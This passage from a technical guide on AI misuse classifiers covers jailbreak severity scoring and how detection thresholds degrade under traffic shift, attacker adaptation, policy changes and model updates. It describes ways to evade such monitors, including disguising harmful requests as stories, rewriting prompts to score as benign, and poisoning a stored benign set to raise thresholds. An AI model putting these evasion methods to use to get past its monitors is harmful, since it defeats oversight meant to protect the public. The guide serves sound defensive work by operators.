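The first jailbreak is 125 times as serious, but both receive the same initial level. Developers could test for this by asking experts to compare pairs of past jailbreaks and checking whether the totals rank each pair the same way the experts do. If they don't, a table that assigns a level to each combination of scores would avoid treating all points as equal.

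Like any single risk score, the total also mixes severity with likelihood, so developers should publish the four scores along with the level.

#### A floor that assessors can only raise

Assessors can raise the initial level if they think the rubric underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Assessors can also raise the level if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse in combination with other unresolved jailbreaks.

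This rule prevents a developer from dismissing an awkward finding with a general appeal to judgement. But assessors can correct the rubric only when it underestimates risk, so final levels will tend to be too high if it overestimates risk just as often. That may be acceptable for the sake of caution, but if too many jailbreaks end up at the top level, developers can no longer use the levels to decide which to fix first. A developer that wants a lower level can still argue for lower scores on the axes, so the rule offers little protection unless someone independent checks those scores.

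#### What the scale is good for

A shared scale helps developers, governments and outside testers identify what they disagree about. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, but dispute how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. With a shared scale, the tester and the developer could at least establish whether they disagree about the capability gain or about how easily others could find the technique.

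A dispute in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one axis. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers allegedly got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models could do the same. If so, the capability gain was small or zero, and a zero would have put the jailbreak at level 0. Others can check a claim like this by running the weaker models. But a company whose product is at stake has an obvious interest in the answer, and Resilient Cyber argues that an existing industry standards body would be a more credible home for the scale. (Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, another scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.)

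*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

Severity levels are also enough to decide which jailbreaks to respond to first. A developer could promise to start work on a critical jailbreak within hours and a low-severity one within weeks, without knowing how many times worse the critical one is. But deciding how many low-severity jailbreaks would justify delaying work on a critical one requires that ratio, which the levels don't provide.

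Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. People can also test EPSS's calibration by comparing its forecasts with what happens. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of which techniques attackers have used.

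Severity also depends on where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more serious against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot, but CJS has no axis for this. An operator that uses another company's model therefore has to adjust the published level to its own situation.

The level can change even if the jailbreak and the model's output don't. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found it at the time, the capability gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and fall to level 0. Assessors should therefore record the date of each rating and the tools they compared the model with.

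## Keeping thresholds valid when conditions change

An operator chooses a threshold for a particular mix of traffic, policy and model. All of these can change while the threshold stays the same. The table separates five kinds of change, although a real incident often combines several.

| Change | Ranking | False-positive rate at the same threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations become more or less common | Stays the same | Stays the same | Too low if violations become more common, too high if they become rarer |
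| New kinds of traffic arrive | May get better or worse | May rise or fall sharply | Wrong by an unknown amount |
| Attackers adapt | Gets worse, because violations move down it | Stays the same | Too high for flagged exchanges, too low for the scores that attackers reach |
| The policy or its labels change | Gets worse if the classifier hasn't learned the new rules | Changes if the new rules reclassify much of the traffic | Wrong for the content affected |
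| The classifier, or the model it reads, changes | May barely change | May rise or fall many times over | Wrong until the operator refits it |

### More violations of the same kinds

Suppose violations at the example service rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, and the new ones resemble the old. The classifier still catches 90% of violations and flags 0.05% of benign exchanges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
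| Correct flags | 90 | 900 |
| False flags | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Exchanges scoring above the old cut-off for the top 500 | 500 | 950 |
| Violations among them | 50 | 500 |

The old probabilities are now far too low. An exchange scored just below 1% has about a 9% chance of being a violation, so a rule that blocks above 1% lets through many exchanges it should stop. The operator can correct the probabilities by multiplying their odds by ten, using the earlier formula for a change in prevalence.

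The ranking is as good as before, but the team can still read only 500 cases a day. If the 950 top-scoring exchanges are in random order, reviewers will find about 263 violations. That is five times as many as before, but only 29% of all violations, down from 56%. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewers would find 500 violations and miss the other 400.

The total number of flags rises by only 16%, which an operator could mistake for a busy day. The number of exchanges above the old top-500 cut-off nearly doubles, which is a much clearer warning.

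Some operators set the threshold to flag a fixed share of recent traffic. This is risky because the threshold rises when misuse surges. If an attack made up 1% of traffic, a system that always flagged 0.1% could catch at most a tenth of it. Setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of benign exchanges avoids this problem.

### New kinds of traffic

A classifier's traffic can change when a company launches a product, enters a new country or lets users upload longer files. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how a change in traffic affects jailbreak detectors. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model it was used with. The Dolly sample had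 only 200 prompts, but sampling error alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

Choosing a new threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. With Llama 2, it also lowered MTK's average detection rate across 12 families of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%, which shows that much of the detector's apparent success had come from flagging too many prompts.

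A small error in a threshold can greatly change how many attacks of a single kind are caught. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. Attacks built from the same template can have almost identical scores, so a slight shift in the threshold can change whether nearly the whole group is caught. The AUROC for this family was 0.942, which did not reveal this sensitivity.

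Default thresholds can be even further off. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. On the combined results, the threshold with the best F1 score was 0.01, not the default 0.5. An operator would have needed labels from the new datasets to find that threshold.

#### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks when prompts become much longer. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes, and chose the thresholds, without long prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that contained whole code repositories. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and used coding requests from the short benign test set, so the two sets differed mainly in length.

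| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-token probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
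| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The two worst probes failed in opposite directions because they combine tokens differently. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The highest-token probe has several parts, and each keeps only the highest score it gives any token. A long prompt gives each part many more chances to score a token highly by accident.

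The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so a harmful passage can stand out and a single odd token matters less. It handled long prompts well without training on any. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues also used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to generate about 2,500 probe designs, the best of which performed similarly to the rolling-window probe.

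Errors at a fixed threshold can come from a poor ranking or only from a badly placed threshold. To find out which, an operator can measure AUROC and recall at the intended false-positive rate on long prompts alone. If both are high, a separate threshold for long prompts may be enough. Otherwise, the operator needs a different probe.

The cascade described earlier, which passes uncertain cases to a language model, had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error estimates had large uncertainty. But if the probe gives a long attack a score too low to count as uncertain, the cascade doesn't pass it to the language model. The language model can also miss long attacks, as Flash-Lite's results show.

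None of this solved the problem of attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each harmful request inside a story and checked that the answers were still harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of these requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

### Confidence on unfamiliar data

If a system sends its least confident verdicts to reviewers, a change in traffic can also affect which cases they see and how many. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that many measures of uncertainty get worse when the data change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested cancer-detection classifiers on images from a different hospital system and found that they became "over-confidently wrong".

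In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confidence cut-off carries over to unfamiliar formats. They trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. During training, they penalized differences between the model's confidence on one version of a case and the probability it gave the right label on another, with a larger penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

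Pham and colleagues then used familiar data to choose a cut-off that let the model decide at least 80% of cases itself. The table shows the results on three unfamiliar tests, with and without the penalty.

| Test | Cases decided, without penalty | Cases decided, with penalty | F1 on decided cases, without penalty | F1 on decided cases, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
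| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs and a written policy) | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (interactions and a written policy) | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

An operator who had planned for people to review 20% of cases would have had to send them 66% of the agent logs in ATBench without the penalty and 27% with it. The model's verdicts across all cases were about equally good with and without the penalty, so the difference came almost entirely from its confidence.

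The higher coverage came with lower F1 scores because the model was deciding harder cases. These results therefore don't show that the penalty made the model better at identifying its own mistakes. An operator who only wants to restore 80% coverage can score a sample in the new format and move the cut-off, without using labels. The operator does need labels to find out how many of the newly accepted verdicts are wrong.

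Rankings can remain useful on new data even when the probabilities are inaccurate. *CorrectGuard* trained a second model to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was right. It covered three guardrails and 13 datasets, leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing on it. For every combination of guardrail and second model, the scores ranked right verdicts above wrong ones better than chance, with an average AUROC between 0.55 and 0.78. But even the best average calibration error was 0.206. The paper recommends using the scores to choose which verdicts to trust or check, and advises against treating them as estimates of accuracy in production.

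An AUROC of 0.55 is barely useful, and the better results still left a lot of work for reviewers. With errors limited to 10% of automatic verdicts, the best second model for each guardrail accepted between 24% and 36% of verdicts. If a ranking survives a change, the operator can use it to decide which cases to check first, but finding the cut-off that meets such an error limit requires labels from the new data.

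### Attackers who change the ranking

Suppose attackers find a way to rewrite requests so that the classifier scores them like ordinary exchanges, and half of the example service's 100 daily violations use this method. The classifier still catches 45 of the other 50 but almost none of the disguised ones. Recall falls from 90% to 45%, but daily flags fall only from 5,090 to 5,045. The number of flags varies by about 70 from day to day by chance, so the operator probably won't notice.

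Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. The disguised requests have the same scores as benign traffic, so catching half of them would mean flagging half of all traffic, or about 5 million exchanges a day. If the AUC was 0.99 before the attack, it is now about 0.75, and changing the threshold can't raise it.

Recalibration doesn't help either. With enough labels, the operator could correctly reduce the average probability of flagged exchanges from 1.8% to 0.9% and give unflagged ones a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Those probabilities would be accurate on average, but a disguised request for a weapon would get the same probability as a homework question. Calibration only maps scores to probabilities, and the scores no longer contain the information needed to tell the two requests apart.

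The operator therefore needs information that the old score doesn't use. The operator could get it by retraining on examples of the attack, checking the model's response as well as the prompt, or looking at an account's behaviour over time. The examples for retraining usually have to come from outside testers, investigations of suspicious accounts or a different detector, because the old classifier won't flag them.

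Adding examples of one attack to a classifier can make it worse at detecting others. MTK compares each prompt with a set of known benign and malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts with examples of an attack MTK was missing. With Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of the target attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator should rerun the tests for every known attack after adding examples of a new one.

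### A new policy

A policy change can make a classifier worse without affecting any score. Suppose the example service prohibits a kind of request it used to allow, which adds 100 violations a day, and the classifier already flags five of them by accident. Recall falls from 90% to 47.5%. The number of flags doesn't change, and precision rises slightly, from 1.8% to 1.9%, because five former false alarms are now correct. An operator who monitored only flags and precision would miss the drop in recall.

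Writing the new rule into a guard model's prompt may not be enough. Pham and colleagues trained their guard from the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which scored an F1 of 4.3 out of 100 when judging agent logs against written policies. Training on several formats raised the score to 64.8, and adding examples with written policies raised it to 70.3. The starting score was low partly because the format was unfamiliar, not just because of the policies.

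Before a new policy takes effect, reviewers should apply it to a stored sample that includes examples of the newly prohibited content, so that the operator can measure recall under the new rules. The operator should also record the policy version with each label, because a calibration function fitted to a mixture of old and new labels won't match either policy. Changes in reviewers' instructions or training can have the same effect as a new policy. The operator can detect a shift in their judgments by having them judge some old cases again without seeing the earlier verdicts.

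### A new classifier or a new model underneath it

A probe reads another model's activations, so updating that model changes the probe's input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

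Replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions caused the largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. A different update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model, cut the false-positive rate by about 95% but also reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. Fewer user complaints after an update may therefore mean that the safeguard has become weaker.

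Changes to the model can also make the ranking worse. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of probe on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that predict refusals were the least fragile.

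Duan repaired the affected probes without new labels by learning to map the updated model's activations back to the old ones. This restored enough of the ranking to count as a repair in all 111 cases that needed one. But Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, and one of them left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator who uses this repair still has to set the threshold again.

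#### Checking and resetting the threshold

The simplest check after an update is to score a stored set of benign prompts again and count how many exceed the threshold. With only 1,000 prompts and a 1% limit, that count depends on about ten of them. Shire and Kim's method uses all the scores by assuming that they follow a normal curve. If benign scores had an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 before the update, about 1% of the curve was above a threshold of −0.5. If the update changes the average to −3.5 and the standard deviation to 1.8, the share rises to almost 5%.

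In their first set of tests, the normal-curve method detected 91.8% of the changes that at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, and raised no alarm for 89.8% of the others. A rule based on a fall in AUROC detected only 1.9% of the changes that had this large an effect. A general statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores detected more of them than the normal-curve method, but raised an alarm for almost half of the other changes.

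If the check fails, the operator can choose a new threshold from the new scores of the same benign prompts. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, those ten can take up the whole 1% allowance and raise the threshold to the lowest of their scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the raised threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Reading the ten or twenty highest-scoring prompts before each reset should reveal this attack and would take a few minutes.

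### Statistical guarantees under shift

Conformal risk control and similar methods guarantee a limit on errors only if future cases resemble the labelled sample. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. Their system sorted users' requests by purpose and passed on cases it wasn't sure about. The target was for 90% of the verdicts it gave to be correct.

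When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, its accuracy on the cases it decided fell to 75.3%. Priye and colleagues reweighted the labelled examples to match the new mix of requests. This raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases. The method worked because the new mix contained the same kinds of requests in different proportions.

Reweighting can't help when the correct answer changes for the same inputs, as it does under a new policy, but fresh labels can. After a small change of this kind, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the share of cases the system decided fell by roughly half. After a larger one, the method couldn't find any threshold that met the target, so the system decided none of the cases. Refusing to decide is the right response to too little evidence, but the operator needs somewhere to send the undecided cases.

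A threshold may still work outside the conditions of its guarantee if it has a safety margin. *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for omissions, applied thresholds from one dataset to another with a 15% limit on missed content. The error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. Error rates on the original datasets had been well below the limit, which left room for them to rise. A safety margin is sensible, but nobody can know in advance whether it will be large enough.

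### A maintenance routine

An operator can combine live monitoring with a fixed test set to identify what has changed. The test prompts stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the classifier, the model it reads or the way the system runs them.

| Scores on the fixed test set | Other evidence | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Flag rates move on the day of an update | New classifier or underlying model | Restore the old version or reset the threshold |
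| Unchanged | More high scores, and reviewers confirm more of them | More violations | Correct the probabilities and add reviewers |
| Unchanged | More flags, and reviewers confirm fewer of them | New kinds of benign traffic | Set a threshold for that traffic |
| Unchanged | Few changes in flags, but testers or investigators find misses | Attackers have adapted | Retrain and widen review |
| Unchanged | Reviewers give old cases different labels | New policy or new labelling practice | Relabel a sample and refit |

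Each day, the operator should compare the number of exchanges in each score band with the number on the same weekday in earlier weeks. It should do this separately for each product, language and range of prompt lengths, because a large change in a small group can be hard to see in the total. It should also count missing scores, since they can look like a sudden drop in abuse when the classifier fails to respond.

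#### Auditing below the threshold

A team can detect an increase in misses by regularly sampling exchanges that score just below the threshold. In the earlier example of lowering the service's threshold, the band just below it contained about 5,000 benign exchanges and two violations a day. A team that reads 100 random exchanges from this band each day will find about one violation a month. If violations in the band rise tenfold, the team will find about 12 a month, enough to make the increase clear.

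The random checks of all unflagged traffic described earlier should also continue. All these checks take time, and the system keeps making mistakes in the meantime. In Priye and colleagues' tests, monitoring detected a small change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

#### Rerunning the tests and refitting

The operator should rerun the fixed tests before every change to the classifier, its prompt, the main model or the software that runs them. The tests should include recent benign traffic, very long prompts, the formats and languages the service handles, and harmful examples from every category. The operator should also check the results for each category separately, because overall results can hide weaker detection in one category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and weakened detection of one kind of harm. The overall checks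 missed the drop, but testing with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed it.

If a test fails, the operator should start with the repair that takes the least work and fits the cause. Choosing a new threshold requires only benign exchanges. A change in prevalence requires a correction to the odds, and other errors in the probabilities require new labels and a new calibration function. Platt scaling is a reasonable first choice after a model update, because it corrects a shift or a stretch in the scores. In Shire and Kim's second set of tests, changes in the average and spread of benign scores explained the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Retraining is necessary only if the ranking has got worse.

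The operator should run the new settings in a shadow deployment before they affect users. The operator should also keep the old classifier, threshold and calibration function as one version, because restoring only one of them could make the problem worse.

### When to stop relying on the scores

Deciding in advance when to stop trusting a score is better than arguing about it during an attack. Suppose the system gives a band of exchanges a 10% probability of being violations, and reviewers label 200 of them. If the probability is accurate, they should find about 20 violations, and a count below 10 or above 32 would occur by chance in fewer than one check in 100. The operator could plan to suspend decisions that rely on the probability, such as comparisons of expected harm, whenever the count falls outside that range.

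The system can then fall back to the ranking, with a threshold that limits false positives on a recent benign sample and a separate review queue for each kind of harm. This requires evidence that the ranking still works. For example, the operator could collect the 100 most recent attacks that investigators or testers found without using the classifier's score. If the classifier used to catch 90 out of 100 such attacks at its usual false-positive rate and now catches fewer than 70, the ranking is too unreliable to use.

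At that point the operator needs a broader safeguard for the affected traffic. It could send every exchange on the topic to a stronger classifier, have people review more cases, or temporarily block the topic, as Anthropic did with most biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Someone should have the authority to take these steps at any hour, and the operator should write into the rule which test results would end them. Otherwise a temporary block could last for months because nobody has the evidence to lift it.
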